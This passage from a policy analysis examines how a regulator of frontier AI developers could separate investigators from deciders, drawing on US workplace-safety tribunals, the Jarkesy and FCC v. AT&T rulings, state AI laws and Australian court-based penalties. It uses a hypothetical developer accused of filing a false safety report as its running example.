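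The CMA can form a group of three deciders for each case, which is easier to staff than a standing committee. But this separates the deciders less from the investigators, since they may work together on other cases. Who drafts the decision could matter even more. A competition decision can run to hundreds of pages, and three people with other work will need help writing it. If the staff who built the case write the first draft, the deciders will see the evidence arranged as the investigators understand it, and will have to notice for themselves what the draft leaves out.

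### California's privacy agency

Unlike the other agencies in this section, the California Privacy Protection Agency must find probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for thinking that a company broke the law, before it can charge the company. It must give the company at least 30 days' notice of the proceeding and a summary of its evidence, and the company can attend with a lawyer. The proceeding is private unless the company asks for it to be public. Halden could use such a proceeding to point out a fault in the test setup before the accusation became public, which might spare the company months of bad press over a mistake.

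If the case goes ahead, a judge from the state's Office of Administrative Hearings, who doesn't work for the agency, holds a hearing and writes a proposed decision. California's Administrative Procedure Act restricts private contact between the enforcement staff and the people deciding the case. The board can adopt the judge's decision, reduce the penalty, or reject the decision and rule for itself, but it must explain a rejection in writing. If the board overruled a judge who had cleared Halden, a court could compare the judge's reasons with the board's.

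The agency's best-known cases haven't tested this design. In 2025 Honda agreed to pay $632,500 and the retailer Tractor Supply agreed to pay $1.35 million over how they handled consumers' privacy rights. Both companies settled and the board approved the orders, so no hearing judge ruled on either case. California didn't extend this design to frontier AI developers.

### What an AI agency would have to copy

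An AI agency would get much of the benefit of separation from a few rules. Someone who will not vote on the penalty should decide whether to bring the case. The deciders should serve fixed terms, and the head of investigations shouldn't appoint them, set their pay or influence whether they keep their posts. In the United States, the president's power to remove officials would complicate this. The deciders also need their own lawyer to help draft the decision, their own technical adviser and a records system that investigators can't open.

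The Commission could adopt some of this by itself. It could appoint officials from outside the AI Office to read Halden's reply, question both sides and recommend a decision. But the AI Act gives the decision to the Commission, so the commissioners could reject the recommendation. Publishing it, with business secrets removed, would at least make them explain why they had rejected it.

Lawyers for the deciders would be fairly easy to find, but people who can judge a test of a frontier model are scarce. Suppose an agency employs ten of them and each investigation needs three. The American rule separates staff case by case, so any of the seven who didn't work on the Halden case could advise the deciders on it and investigate another developer the next month. The agency would lose only the weeks the adviser spent on that case. A stricter separation might require it to assign two evaluators permanently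 to the deciders, which would reduce its capacity to investigate by a fifth.

Under the cheaper version, evaluators would check their colleagues' work and might go easy on it, knowing that those colleagues would soon check theirs. The ban on advising in a "factually related" case could also exclude more people than the agency expects. If Halden and a competitor used the same outside testers, the evaluators on both cases might have to stay away from both decisions, leaving four of the ten available.

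The agency could instead appoint part-time deciders or advisers from universities, much as the FCA's committee uses people who don't work for the FCA. A committee that hears only a few big cases a year wouldn't need them full-time. Many academics in this field have consulted for developers or hope to work for them, so the agency would have to check for conflicts of interest and lose some of the best candidates.

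The agency could also save its specialists for the cases that need them. One official who hadn't worked on the case could decide whether Halden handed over its documents on time, as in the CNIL's simplified procedure, because that isn't a technical question. The technical adviser would then be free for disputes such as whether the cyberattack tests were faulty. The cap on fines under the simpler procedure would have to stay low, or the agency might be tempted to send hard cases through it. A large fine for withholding evidence should still go to the full committee.

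## Giving the decision to a separate tribunal

Even a well-designed enforcement committee shares a budget and a reputation with the investigators whose cases it judges. A separate tribunal has its own budget and reputation, as the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) does in American workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, writes and enforces the rules.

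### A compromise in Congress

Neither the Constitution nor the Administrative Procedure Act required a separate tribunal. In 1941 a committee appointed by President Roosevelt advised against separate tribunals for federal agencies in general, because it expected muddled policy and friction between the bodies.

*Administrative Separation of Functions* (Mintz 1998) describes how Congress came to choose a separate tribunal for workplace safety cases in 1970. Unions wanted the Labor Department to write the rules, enforce them and decide cases. Business groups feared that a department with all those powers would abuse them, so they wanted one independent board to write the rules and another to decide cases. Senator Jacob Javits proposed the compromise that became law. The department would write and enforce the rules, and a three-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the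 Senate, would decide contested cases. Javits expected the commission to work faster than the department and to look fairer. He also thought the labor secretary would be too busy to judge so many cases personally.

Congress copied the workplace safety arrangement for mines in 1977. It had already separated bringing cases from deciding them in labour law in 1947, but there the body that decided cases also made most of the policy. In workplace safety the department makes the policy, and the commission's attempts to interpret the rules independently caused years of litigation.

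### One citation, from the coke ovens to the Supreme Court

OSHA cited CF&I Steel for breaking its safety rule on coke ovens, which bake coal into fuel for making steel. An OSHA citation describes the violation, sets a deadline for fixing it and usually proposes a penalty. The citation becomes final if the employer doesn't contest it within 15 working days. Workers' representatives can object only to the deadline.

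When an employer contests a citation, the Labor Department files a complaint and has to prove its case before an administrative law judge who works for the Review Commission. The judge's ruling becomes final after 30 days unless any of the three commissioners calls the case up for review. CF&I lost before the judge, but the commissioners reviewed the case and overturned the ruling.

The commissioners disagreed with OSHA about the rule's requirement for a "respiratory protection program". They thought it meant only that CF&I had to train workers to use respirators properly, while OSHA thought the company also had to make sure that the respirators fitted. The Labor Department appealed, and a federal appeals court sided with the commission because it was the body that decided cases. Other appeals courts had also preferred the commission's readings, so OSHA could write a rule and then have the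 commission interpret it differently when an employer contested a citation.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the ruling in *Martin v. OSHRC* in 1991. It held that courts should accept the Labor Department's reasonable reading of its own rule even if the commission prefers another. The department had written the rule and saw far more safety problems than the commission, which hears only contested cases. Congress had also rejected the separate rule-writing board in 1970 so that one official would answer for the rules and how they worked. The justices concluded that Congress had meant the commission to find facts and apply the rules to them, much as a court would.

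Under *Martin*, a department's reading can deserve acceptance even if it first appears in a citation, but not if its lawyers first offer it on appeal. This could be hard on a developer. Suppose Congress set up an AI tribunal the same way and a Commerce Department official wrote the criteria for a "substantial modification". Halden gives an old model access to new software tools without publishing a new report, and the agency charges it, arguing that adding tools counts. The tribunal might think the criteria cover only further training, but it would have to accept the agency's reading if that reading was reasonable. Halden's best reply would be that nobody had warned it, since the Supreme Court said that a lack of notice can count against a reading first announced in a citation.

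Courts might defer less to such an agency today. In 2019 the Supreme Court told judges to defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only when the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading draws on the agency's expertise. In 2024 it told them to stop deferring to agencies' readings of statutes. A legislature that wants the rule-writer's reading to prevail over the tribunal's would now be wise to say so in the law.

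### Counting violations and dropping cases

*Martin* concerned a rule, and the Review Commission soon resisted extending the decision to the Occupational Safety and Health Act itself. After an explosion at a fertiliser plant injured 87 workers, OSHA accused the owner, Arcadian, of 87 violations of the Act's general duty to keep workplaces safe and proposed a $50,000 penalty for each, or $4.35 million in all. The commissioners held that the hazard was a single violation however many people it hurt, and that they owed no deference to OSHA's reading of the statute. An appeals court agreed in 1997 that the Act didn't allow a separate penalty for each worker, but it didn't settle the question of deference.

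Mintz thought the commission might have been right about the Act but called its reasons for not deferring "very troublesome". The same dispute could decide whether Halden's maximum penalty under the FRONTIER Act is $1 million or $200 million, depending on whether a false report counts as one violation or a new one each day. If lawmakers left that question open, the agency would have an obvious interest in the larger number, which is a reason to let someone else answer it.

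A separate tribunal has much less control over cases the agency wants to drop. In the 1985 case *Cuyahoga Valley Railway*, OSHA cited a railway company and then decided to withdraw it. The workers' union objected, and the Review Commission ordered its judge to consider the objections. The Supreme Court held that the commission had no power to do that, because the decision to prosecute belonged to the labor secretary. If a friendly official withdrew the charge against Halden, an AI tribunal with the same powers couldn't stop the withdrawal.

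### Has the split made enforcement fairer or weaker?

In 1986 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, reviewed the workplace and mine safety programmes, drawing on research by the legal scholar George Robert Johnson. It was "unable to conclude" that giving decisions to a separate tribunal had made them fairer. It criticised the policy conflict between OSHA and the Review Commission, and recommended that such tribunals generally accept the rule-writer's interpretation. The Supreme Court required this in 1991.

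Some critics blame the split for OSHA's disappointing results. Kenneth Culp Davis and Richard Pierce, who wrote a leading treatise on administrative law, argued that opponents of a new programme can cripple it by insisting on separate agencies. Employers did ask for the split to limit the Labor Department's power, and the commission has blocked important OSHA initiatives.

Mintz doubted that a single agency would have done much better. An independent judge would still have held the hearing, and the labor secretary would have decided the appeal without being able to consult the OSHA staff who built the case. Mintz had been a senior Labor Department lawyer for workplace safety until 1982 and was critical of the commission, so his defence of the split carries some weight. He also thought the split probably looks fairer, whether or not it is.

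The commission's judges seem reasonably quick. OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026) reports that they closed 1,753 cases in fiscal year 2025, of which only 23 went to a hearing. They closed 91% of complex cases within 20 months. Cases with proposed penalties of at least $205,000 go to a settlement judge. Small employers with simple cases and penalties of up to $20,000 can use a shorter procedure without most of the paperwork. An AI tribunal could adopt both procedures.

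Contesting a citation also postpones the duty to fix the hazard, which gives employers a reason to contest even a justified citation. OSHA cited Caterpillar in 1979 for exposing workers to too much lead. In 1986 the Review Commission sent the case back to a judge for more fact-finding, and the exposure had continued all that time, according to a congressional report quoted by Scott and Adams (2024). Congress could have kept the separate tribunal and still required employers to fix hazards while their cases were pending.

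### A tribunal with nobody to decide

The Review Commission needs two commissioners to decide a case, and it has not always had them. In December 2024, Bobby Scott and Alma Adams, two senior Democrats on the House committee that oversees workplace safety, wrote to the Commission's only remaining member. They quoted 2003 testimony from a US Chamber of Commerce witness that even two commissioners seldom agreed on everything in a big case, so cases waited for a third, and that by the time a third had arrived and learned the job, one of the others was often about to leave.

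The commission lost its quorum on April 28, 2023. Its chair, Cynthia Attwood, then served alone for two years until her term expired. After that, the commission had no commissioners for almost seven months.

| Fiscal year (to September) | Cases the commissioners' level closed | Cases pending at year end | Average age of pending cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17 | 20 | 12 months |
| 2024 | 0 | 32 | 16 months |
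| 2025 | 1, by settlement | 33 | 26 months |

Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker-safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025) explained that an employer doesn't have to pay the fine or make the safety changes while its case is pending. Scott and Adams listed pending cases involving unguarded machinery, lead and releases of explosive vapour. One concerned a citation from December 2016.

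Attwood had added to the backlog by calling up 15 of the 29 cases then waiting. A single commissioner can call up a case, but it takes two to decide it. Scott and Adams asked her to stop, because employers could go straight to the appeals courts if she didn't call up their cases.

Jonathan Snare became chairman of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) in November 2025 and was still the only commissioner listed in June 2026, according to OSHRC. OSHRC announced that it had put another judge's decision under review in May 2026, although it had no quorum to decide the case. OSHRC's *Commission Monthly Case Activity for July 2026* (2026) shows 36 cases pending and none resolved that month. The oldest, against Midvale Paper Box Company, had reached the commissioners in October 2021, and the parties had long since finished their written arguments, according to OSHRC's *Commissioners'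 Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on June 30, 2026* (2026).

Snare's previous job shows another limit of formal independence. Until he joined the commission, he was a senior official in the Labor Department's legal office, which argues OSHA's cases before the commission. He may be scrupulously fair, but the law that made the commission a separate body doesn't stop a president from choosing its members from that office.

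The mine safety commission has had similar trouble. In May 2026 the Trump administration fired one of its members, closed its Pittsburgh office and dismissed dozens of staff (Bloomberg Government, *Mine-Safety Agency Shakeup Will Bring Backlog to Review Process*, 2026). Lawyers expected the commission to lose its quorum in August, when two more terms would end. Replacements must be experts in mine safety, which narrows the choice, and the administration hadn't named any. The commission also faced a constitutional challenge to its authority, part of a wider campaign against tribunals in the executive branch. The challenge failed on procedural grounds in August (Guillén, *Challenge to mine safety commission fizzles on procedural grounds*, 2026), so another company could still make the same argument.

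An AI law could prevent much of this by making the judge's decision final if the tribunal had no quorum for, say, 90 days. Halden could then appeal to a court. The law could also let members stay until their successors arrive. Neither rule would help if a government refused to fund the tribunal, but either would keep a penalty from waiting five years for the Senate to vote on a nominee.

### Sending only some cases outside

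Congress has also tried splitting penalty decisions by type of case. From 1987 it let the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both bring and decide some civil penalty cases, because suing in court had worked badly. When lawmakers reconsidered this in 1992, they found no evidence that the FAA had judged unfairly and let it keep most of the cases. But they moved cases against pilots, flight engineers and mechanics to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent body that already decided whether the FAA could revoke a pilot's certificate.

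Their main reason was that the FAA runs air traffic control. After an accident, it might have to decide whether the pilot or its own controller was at fault, and blaming the controller could expose the agency to a lawsuit.

AI regulators could end up in the same position. Suppose government evaluators test Halden's model before release and find nothing alarming, but the model later helps someone break into a hospital's computers. If the regulator accuses Halden of hiding a danger, Halden may answer that the government's own testers missed it too. The agency would then have to assess its own work to decide the case. Sending only such cases to an outside tribunal would let the agency keep deciding routine ones, such as those over late documents.

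### Competition and privacy

Canada has used a separate tribunal in competition law since 1986. The Commissioner of Competition investigates and then has to apply to the Competition Tribunal, where Federal Court judges sit with lay members with backgrounds in fields such as economics and business. In December 2022 the tribunal rejected the commissioner's attempt to block the telecoms company Rogers from taking over its competitor Shaw, less than eight months after the application. The case shows that a separate tribunal can decide quickly and rule against the investigator, though a dispute over past conduct may take longer than a merger case, where a deal is waiting on the result.

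A Canadian government bill, C-27, would have created another tribunal, for privacy cases. The privacy commissioner would have decided whether a company broke the law and recommended a penalty, and the tribunal would have decided whether to impose it. Unless the company appealed, the tribunal would have had to rely on the commissioner's findings. Halden mainly disputes whether its report was false, so a separate decision on the penalty amount alone would give it little protection against prejudgment. The bill, which also contained a general AI law, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

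The British government considered a similar change in 2011, when it was planning to merge its two competition authorities. Under one option, the new authority, the CMA, would have prosecuted companies before the Competition Appeal Tribunal. In 2012 the government decided to leave the first decision with the authority and separate its staff more clearly, which led to the CMA's case decision groups. Fined companies could already have the tribunal re-examine their whole case on appeal, so the rejected option would mostly have changed who decided first. It would have spared innocent companies months of waiting for a wrongful fine to be overturned, but it would also have required the authority to prove every contested case at a full hearing.

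### Would there be enough AI cases?

A specialist tribunal learns its subject by deciding cases, and there might not be many about frontier AI. The European Commission hasn't formally accused any developer yet. Ten cases a year would be a lot for a future regulator. If developers went to a hearing as rarely as employers do at the US Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, about once in 76 cases, that would mean one hearing every seven or eight years. Developers facing fines in the hundreds of millions would probably fight much more often, but even if half of them went to a hearing, the tribunal would hold only five a year.

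Five big cases could keep three members fairly busy, because each might involve weeks of expert evidence. A single case or none, which seems more likely in the early years, would leave them idle. It would then be hard to recruit a respected specialist for the job, or to persuade a legislature to keep paying for it. The amount of money is a minor problem, since OSHRC spent only $15.4 million in fiscal 2025.

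Conflicts of interest already make it hard for an agency to use outside experts, and they could prevent a small tribunal from deciding a case. If two members of a three-member tribunal had to step aside from Halden's case, the tribunal would have no quorum. A rule requiring expertise, like the one for mine safety, would make substitutes harder to find.

Canada's mixed membership avoids much of this. Judges with other work could hear AI cases as they arose, sitting with two technical members chosen from a list of perhaps 15 part-time experts. If some experts had conflicts of interest in a case, plenty of others would be available. The technical members would get little practice at judging, but they would spend the rest of the year evaluating models or doing research, which is probably a better way to keep up with the field than waiting for a case.

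A legislature could also give AI cases to an existing tribunal that handles competition, privacy or online safety. Its members would already know how to run a hearing and weigh expert evidence, though they would need technical help to judge whether Halden's test setup was faulty. The tribunal would hear more cases than one that handled only AI, so more companies would be waiting for its decisions and a government would find it harder to leave its seats vacant.

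## Leaving the penalty to a court

The Review Commission is independent of OSHA's inspectors, but it is an executive body that decides cases without a jury. The US Constitution doesn't allow that for some penalties. The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury trial in "Suits at common law" worth more than twenty dollars, and the Supreme Court explained in two recent rulings how this affects agencies that want to punish companies. Congress would have to write any federal AI penalty to comply with those rulings.

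### Why the SEC needs a jury

In 2013 the SEC accused George Jarkesy and his firm, Patriot28, of securities fraud. It brought the case before one of its own judges and ordered them to pay a civil penalty of $300,000. They argued that they were entitled to a jury trial, and six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy et al* (2024).

Chief Justice John Roberts began by asking whether the SEC's case resembled those that English and early American courts would have tried before a jury. That depends on the accusation and the remedy, and the remedy matters more. Money that only restores the victim's position may not require a jury, but money meant to punish or deter does. The securities laws tie the size of a penalty to how blameworthy the defendant is, whether others need deterring and whether the defendant has offended before. The SEC also doesn't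 have to pass the money on to victims. The accusation was another reason to require a jury, because the old fraud suits also concerned people who had misrepresented or hidden important facts.

Roberts then considered an exception for **public rights**, matters that Congress and the executive could historically settle without a court. The Supreme Court listed tax collection, parts of customs law, immigration, relations with Native American tribes, public lands and public benefits. The SEC argued that Congress had created new duties and could therefore let an agency decide who had broken them. The Court rejected this argument because it would let Congress remove the jury from almost any traditional claim by sending the claim to an agency.

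The justices did not overrule *Atlas Roofing*, a 1977 case in which the Court had let the Review Commission penalise employers without a jury. Congress had created the workplace safety duties, which had no equivalent in the common law, unlike the SEC's fraud rules. That distinction leaves the workplace safety system in place for now, but nobody knows how many other agencies it protects. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented in *Jarkesy*, warned that the ruling could threaten more than 200 penalty laws.

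A defendant in court gains more than a jury trial. The SEC's judges could admit hearsay and other evidence that a federal court would exclude, and the SEC itself settled disputes over access to documents. Appeals courts had to accept the SEC's findings of fact if the record supported them well enough. If an American agency had used the same procedure against Halden, it could have relied on an outside tester's second-hand account of what the manager said, and an appeals court might have had to accept the resulting finding.

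In *Tull v. United States* (1987), a water pollution case, the Supreme Court held that a jury must decide whether a company is liable for a civil penalty, but a judge may set the amount. If the government sued Halden for a false report, a jury would decide whether the report was false and whether the manager knew it. A judge could then set the penalty at, say, $5 million or $150 million.

### An order that nobody has to pay

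The second case concerned the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies. AT&T and Verizon had sold their customers' location data, through intermediaries, to companies offering services such as roadside assistance. In 2018 journalists reported that others were abusing the data. One company let law enforcement officers look up a phone's location if they uploaded a warrant or similar document, and a Missouri sheriff reportedly gained access by uploading irrelevant documents.

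In 2020 the FCC sent AT&T and Verizon notices of its accusations, and they replied in writing. In 2024 it found both liable and ordered penalties of about $57 million for AT&T and $47 million for Verizon. A company that receives such an order can pay and challenge it in an appeals court, which has no jury and defers to the FCC on the facts. If the company does nothing instead, the Justice Department has five years to sue for the money, and the case starts over if it does.

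AT&T and Verizon both paid their FCC penalties and appealed. One appeals court threw out AT&T's penalty because the FCC had already found the facts and declared guilt before a jury could be involved. Another upheld Verizon's because the FCC's order didn't force the company to pay.

In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (June 4, 2026), eight Supreme Court justices sided with the FCC. Roberts wrote that the Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury trial before anyone's legal obligations are finally settled, but doesn't require the trial to happen at a particular stage. In 1915 the Court had allowed a commission to order railways to compensate overcharged customers, because the customers still had to win before a jury to get the money. The FCC's orders settle even less, because the agency can't seize a company's assets, unpaid penalties don't accrue interest, and the FCC can't hold an unpaid order against the company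 in other proceedings.

The FCC's findings also carry no weight at the later trial, which proceeds "as if no trial whatever had been had". Roberts used this to distinguish *Jarkesy*, where the SEC could take its penalties out of people's wages or tax refunds, and a defendant couldn't dispute the violation again if the SEC went to court to collect.

The carriers said that an FCC order damages a company's reputation even if the company never pays. The Supreme Court answered that a lawsuit or an indictment can also damage a reputation, and nobody is entitled to a jury before one is filed. The carriers also complained that a company that refuses to pay might wait years for a trial that never comes. Chief Justice Roberts compared this complaint to a defendant objecting when the prosecutor drops the charges.

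The comparison with an indictment is imperfect. A prosecutor files an indictment before hearing the defence, but the FCC considers the company's reply before it issues an order declaring the company liable. If the Justice Department never sues, the finding stays on the public record and no jury tests it. The company can pay the penalty and then seek review, but it gives up a jury trial by doing so.

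Justice Clarence Thomas, the only dissenter, agreed with the majority about how the law should work from now on, but thought the carriers deserved a chance to respond to the orders with that knowledge. The FCC had written in the orders that payment "shall be made" within 30 days, and insisted at the time that it could impose such penalties without a court. Some courts had refused to let companies dispute the FCC's reading of the law in collection suits, and when AT&T and Verizon paid, no carrier had ever had a jury trial in such a suit. Thomas thought the Court was punishing the carriers for obeying an order they believed was binding. The majority didn't rule on whether they could get a refund on the ground that the orders had misled them.

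Thomas's account of the past is convincing, and the majority hardly disputes it. The statute always gave companies the right to a jury, but that right did them little good while the FCC's orders looked compulsory. Anyone who copies the FCC's procedure risks the same problem.

### How Congress could use the ruling

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, suggests how to copy the FCC's procedure safely. An agency could investigate, hold an informal hearing and reach a preliminary view, as long as the government has to prove its case to a jury before it collects a penalty. The law should rule out interest and late-payment penalties, and bar the agency from using an unpaid order against the company elsewhere. At least eleven other federal laws already have similar procedures. Under one, the energy regulator can assess a penalty over a hydropower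 project and sue if the company hasn't paid within 60 days.

In Halden's case, a federal AI agency could rerun the cyberattack tests, publish a reasoned finding that the report was false and set a penalty of perhaps $100 million. Customers and other developers would learn what the agency thought the law required. Halden could refuse to pay, and the government would then have to persuade a jury using the test results and the manager's emails. The agency's finding wouldn't count as evidence that the report was false, so its evaluators would have to explain their work again from the start.

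The Congressional Research Service expects more companies may now refuse to pay a penalty and wait to be sued, although a trial is expensive and bad for a company's image. That would give the Justice Department more control over which cases go to court. Its lawyers might decline a case that the agency considers strong because they are short of staff or have other priorities. Congress could avoid this by letting the agency file its own lawsuits. According to the briefing, some commentators expect only a small increase in the department's workload.

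Another option is to let the accused company choose between the agency's judges and a federal court. A company can waive its right to a jury, so a penalty from the agency would rest on the company's choice. Some members of Congress proposed this after *Jarkesy*, and the *AT&T* ruling gives it some support. It would reverse the old arrangement at the SEC, where the agency chose who heard the case. Halden might prefer the agency's judge if it thought a technical specialist would understand its argument about the faulty test setup, or a jury if it had a sympathetic manager who could testify.

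### What remains unsettled for an AI law

A penalty for lying in a safety report would almost certainly require a jury trial, because it is meant to punish and a ban on knowingly false statements closely resembles fraud. The match isn't exact, since someone suing for fraud traditionally had to show that they had relied on the lie and suffered a loss. But the SEC's fraud rules also differed from traditional fraud law, and the Supreme Court said that a close relationship was enough.

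It is harder to predict whether a court must decide the penalties for other breaches. Nobody could have sued in 1791 over a late incident report or a missing entry in a government register. An agency could argue that these duties are new, like the ones in *Atlas Roofing*, so it can punish a breach itself. A developer would reply that the penalty is still a punishment and that the remedy matters more than the accusation. The developer's argument looks stronger after *Jarkesy*, but *Atlas Roofing* involved penalties too, and the Court chose not to overrule it.

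Lower courts disagree about how far to extend *Jarkesy*. *Finding Jarkesy's Limit*, an article in Notice & Comment, describes rulings that used the case to stop tobacco penalties by the Food and Drug Administration and to cancel an FTC order over a tax company's advertising of "free" services. The FTC's order told the company to stop doing something and didn't demand money, so if other courts followed that ruling, an AI regulator might need a judge even to order a developer to correct a safety report. The article's author, Gilbert Orbea, considers the broadest rulings mistaken. His organisation represented groups that supported the FCC in the *AT&T* case, but the Supreme Court rejected the broad reading that had won in the lower court.

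The biggest open issue is whether an AI penalty could fall under the public rights exception. The Supreme Court is considering its limits in a case about Sun Valley Orchards, a New Jersey farm that employed foreign workers on temporary visas. The Labor Department fined the farm about half a million dollars over unsafe drinking water, crowded rooms, unpaid wages and other violations. An appeals court held that the department should have gone to court.

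According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Labor v. Sun Valley Orchards, LLC*, the justices are considering whether Congress can let the Department of Labor make the first decision on money owed by employers who break the "terms and conditions" of the visa programme. In the headings of its *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (Sauer, 2026), the government disagrees with the farm, denying that the type of remedy decides the matter and rejecting a comparison with an ordinary lawsuit for breach of contract.

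The justices seemed divided at the November 10 hearing, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). Roberts suggested that the government was stretching the executive's broad power over immigration too far. The government's lawyer, Sarah Harris, said requiring the government to go to court for every civil penalty would be "the nuclear option". Justice Elena Kagan asked why the government couldn't always go to court, and Harris predicted massive under-enforcement because the government has limited resources.

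If the department wins only because the case involves immigration, the ruling will do little for AI law. AI safety isn't among the public rights the Court has recognised, and a model that an American company sells to American customers has no obvious link to any of them. A wider ruling, covering the conditions of any government programme that companies choose to join, might help, because Congress could then argue that a developer who took a federal licence had also accepted the agency's penalties. That argument would be weak if every developer needed the licence to operate, because joining would hardly be a choice.

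A cautious Congress would therefore send AI penalties to court whatever the outcome of *Sun Valley*. States have more freedom because the Seventh Amendment applies only to the federal government. That is why California's privacy agency can still decide its own penalty cases, although state constitutions have their own jury rights.

### Who sues under the AI laws

California and New York have nonetheless left AI penalties to the courts, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would do the same nationwide.

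| Law or bill | Who receives safety reports | Who can sue | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
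| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce | The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general | $1 million per violation per day | Not passed |

In California, developers report serious incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which can't punish them. Only the attorney general can sue, and can use general state powers to demand documents before deciding whether to. The penalty applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and depends on how serious the violation was.

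A maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny for these companies. It is about 0.01% of Halden's turnover, while the EU's maximum is 3% of turnover. A trial with expert witnesses could easily cost each side more than the penalty. Halden would probably worry more about the trial than the penalty, because its staff would have to testify in public. But an attorney general with a limited budget might doubt that such a case was worth bringing.

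Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the rules, review the incident reports that developers would have to send within 72 hours, and license the private verifiers that assess the largest developers. But the Under Secretary couldn't impose a penalty or sue for one. The bill increases the possible penalties by counting each day separately, but even the fixed penalty for failing to register, $10,000 a day, would require a lawsuit.

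The bill covers investigation in much less detail. The Under Secretary and the US attorney general could see the verifiers' unredacted reports and supporting materials, and the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of the largest developers. But the US House text gives neither official a general power to demand documents, interview staff or test a model before a lawsuit. Suppose Halden were too small to need a verifier, and an outside tester said that the published report had left out bad results. The Commission could order Halden to hand over the testers' logs, but the US attorney general might have to sue first and then request them as evidence. A judge could dismiss the case before then if the complaint didn't contain enough facts.

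The bill doesn't let the Justice Department demand documents before it sues, but Congress could add that power and still leave penalties to a court. The department can already make such demands in competition cases. Without the same power in AI cases, it would depend on whistleblowers, verifiers and whatever developers chose to disclose.

State attorneys general would be a backup if the US attorney general refused to act. They could opt in to receive developers' reports, and could then sue for the same federal penalties. They would have to notify the federal government before suing, or at the same time if earlier notice wasn't feasible. If the US attorney general then sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause, and it would resume if the federal case were dismissed without a binding decision on the merits.

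In exchange, the states would lose much of their authority. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A state attorney general could still pursue Halden for a false report, but only under federal law, and the federal government could intervene at any time.

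The bill would also give the court little guidance on the amount. It sets a maximum but, unlike the EU's AI Act, lists no factors to consider. In Halden's case, a judge who accepted the daily count could choose any figure up to $200 million. Courts would probably borrow factors from other penalty laws, but the first few developers taken to court would have little idea what to expect.

The penalty for defying an emergency order could raise a new version of the dispute in *AT&T*. The government would have to sue to collect it, but the developer couldn't argue in that suit that the order was invalid. The developer would have to challenge the order separately, before a judge who would decide without a jury and defer to the Secretary of Commerce. In *AT&T*, the Supreme Court approved the FCC's procedure partly because companies could contest everything at trial.

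### Australia's experience

For decades, Australia has relied on courts to set large penalties. Its competition regulator, the ACCC, and its securities regulator, ASIC, can demand documents, question witnesses and file their own lawsuits. But to get a large penalty, they have to prove their case to a federal judge, who sits without a jury and decides the amount.

Australia's constitution is part of the reason. The High Court has long held that only courts can exercise the federal government's judicial power. In *Brandy* (1995), it struck down a system in which a human rights commission decided discrimination complaints and then registered its decisions with a court, which made them enforceable like judgments. Registration wasn't enough because no judge had heard the complaint. The US Supreme Court found a similar problem with the SEC, but its ruling rested on the right to a jury trial.

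For smaller breaches, Australian regulators can send a company an infringement notice proposing a fixed sum. The company can pay, which ends the matter without an admission, or refuse and make the regulator sue. These notices resemble the FCC's orders, but the amounts are usually small, so a company has less to lose by refusing.

Courts can still impose large penalties. The ACCC sued Volkswagen in 2016 for misleading the government about its diesel cars' emissions. In 2019 a judge ordered the company to pay A$125 million, and an appeals court upheld the penalty in 2021. Since 2022 the maximum for many breaches of competition and consumer law has been A$50 million, three times the benefit the company gained or 30% of its relevant Australian turnover, whichever is greatest.

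The system depends on regulators being willing to sue, and ASIC often wasn't. A public inquiry into Australian banking, led by the former High Court judge Kenneth Hayne, heard that banks had charged customers for advice they never received, and in some cases had kept charging customers who had died. In his February 2019 report, Hayne found that ASIC usually responded to misconduct by seeking an agreed outcome and seldom asked a court to punish a large company. He wanted ASIC to start by asking why it shouldn't go to court.

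Hayne thought ASIC should use its existing power to sue more often, and he didn't blame the court-based system. A regulator that sets penalties itself can also prefer cooperation, as the Commission does with its technical dialogues. But having to go to court makes a soft approach more tempting, because a regulator that must prove its case to a judge risks a public defeat and a large legal bill, while an agreement gives it a result to announce within months.

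ASIC adopted "Why not litigate?" as its approach but soon lost a case against Westpac, one of the country's biggest banks. It had accused Westpac of approving home loans without properly checking that borrowers could afford them. The two sides had agreed on an A$35 million penalty, but in 2018 the judge refused to approve it because the agreed facts didn't clearly show that Westpac had broken the law. ASIC went to trial and lost in 2019, lost again on appeal in 2020, and had dropped the slogan by 2021.

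If the judge had simply signed the agreement, Westpac would have paid A$35 million for conduct the courts later found lawful, and nobody would have discovered this. The case also suggests how an AI regulator's first lawsuit might go. The law is new and vague, so the regulator could easily lose on what it means even if the facts are right. A loss would still show other developers what the law allows, but it might discourage the regulator from suing again.

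### How settlement gives the decision back

Most penalty cases end in a settlement, as Velikonja found at the SEC. When a case settles, officials and the company agree on the amount, even if the law says that a court decides.

The prospect of a trial still affects the size of a settlement. Suppose Halden and the government both think the government has a 50% chance of winning and that a judge would then set a penalty of $100 million. The expected penalty is $50 million. If a trial would cost Halden $10 million, it should prefer any settlement below $60 million. If a trial would cost the government $5 million, it should accept anything above $45 million. The officials and Halden's lawyers can agree on any figure in between without a judge or jury looking at the evidence.

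A stronger defence lowers the whole range. If Halden found proof that the test setup was faulty and the government's chance of winning fell to 20%, the range would be $15 million to $30 million. The right to a trial therefore protects even companies that never go to trial, if they can afford one.

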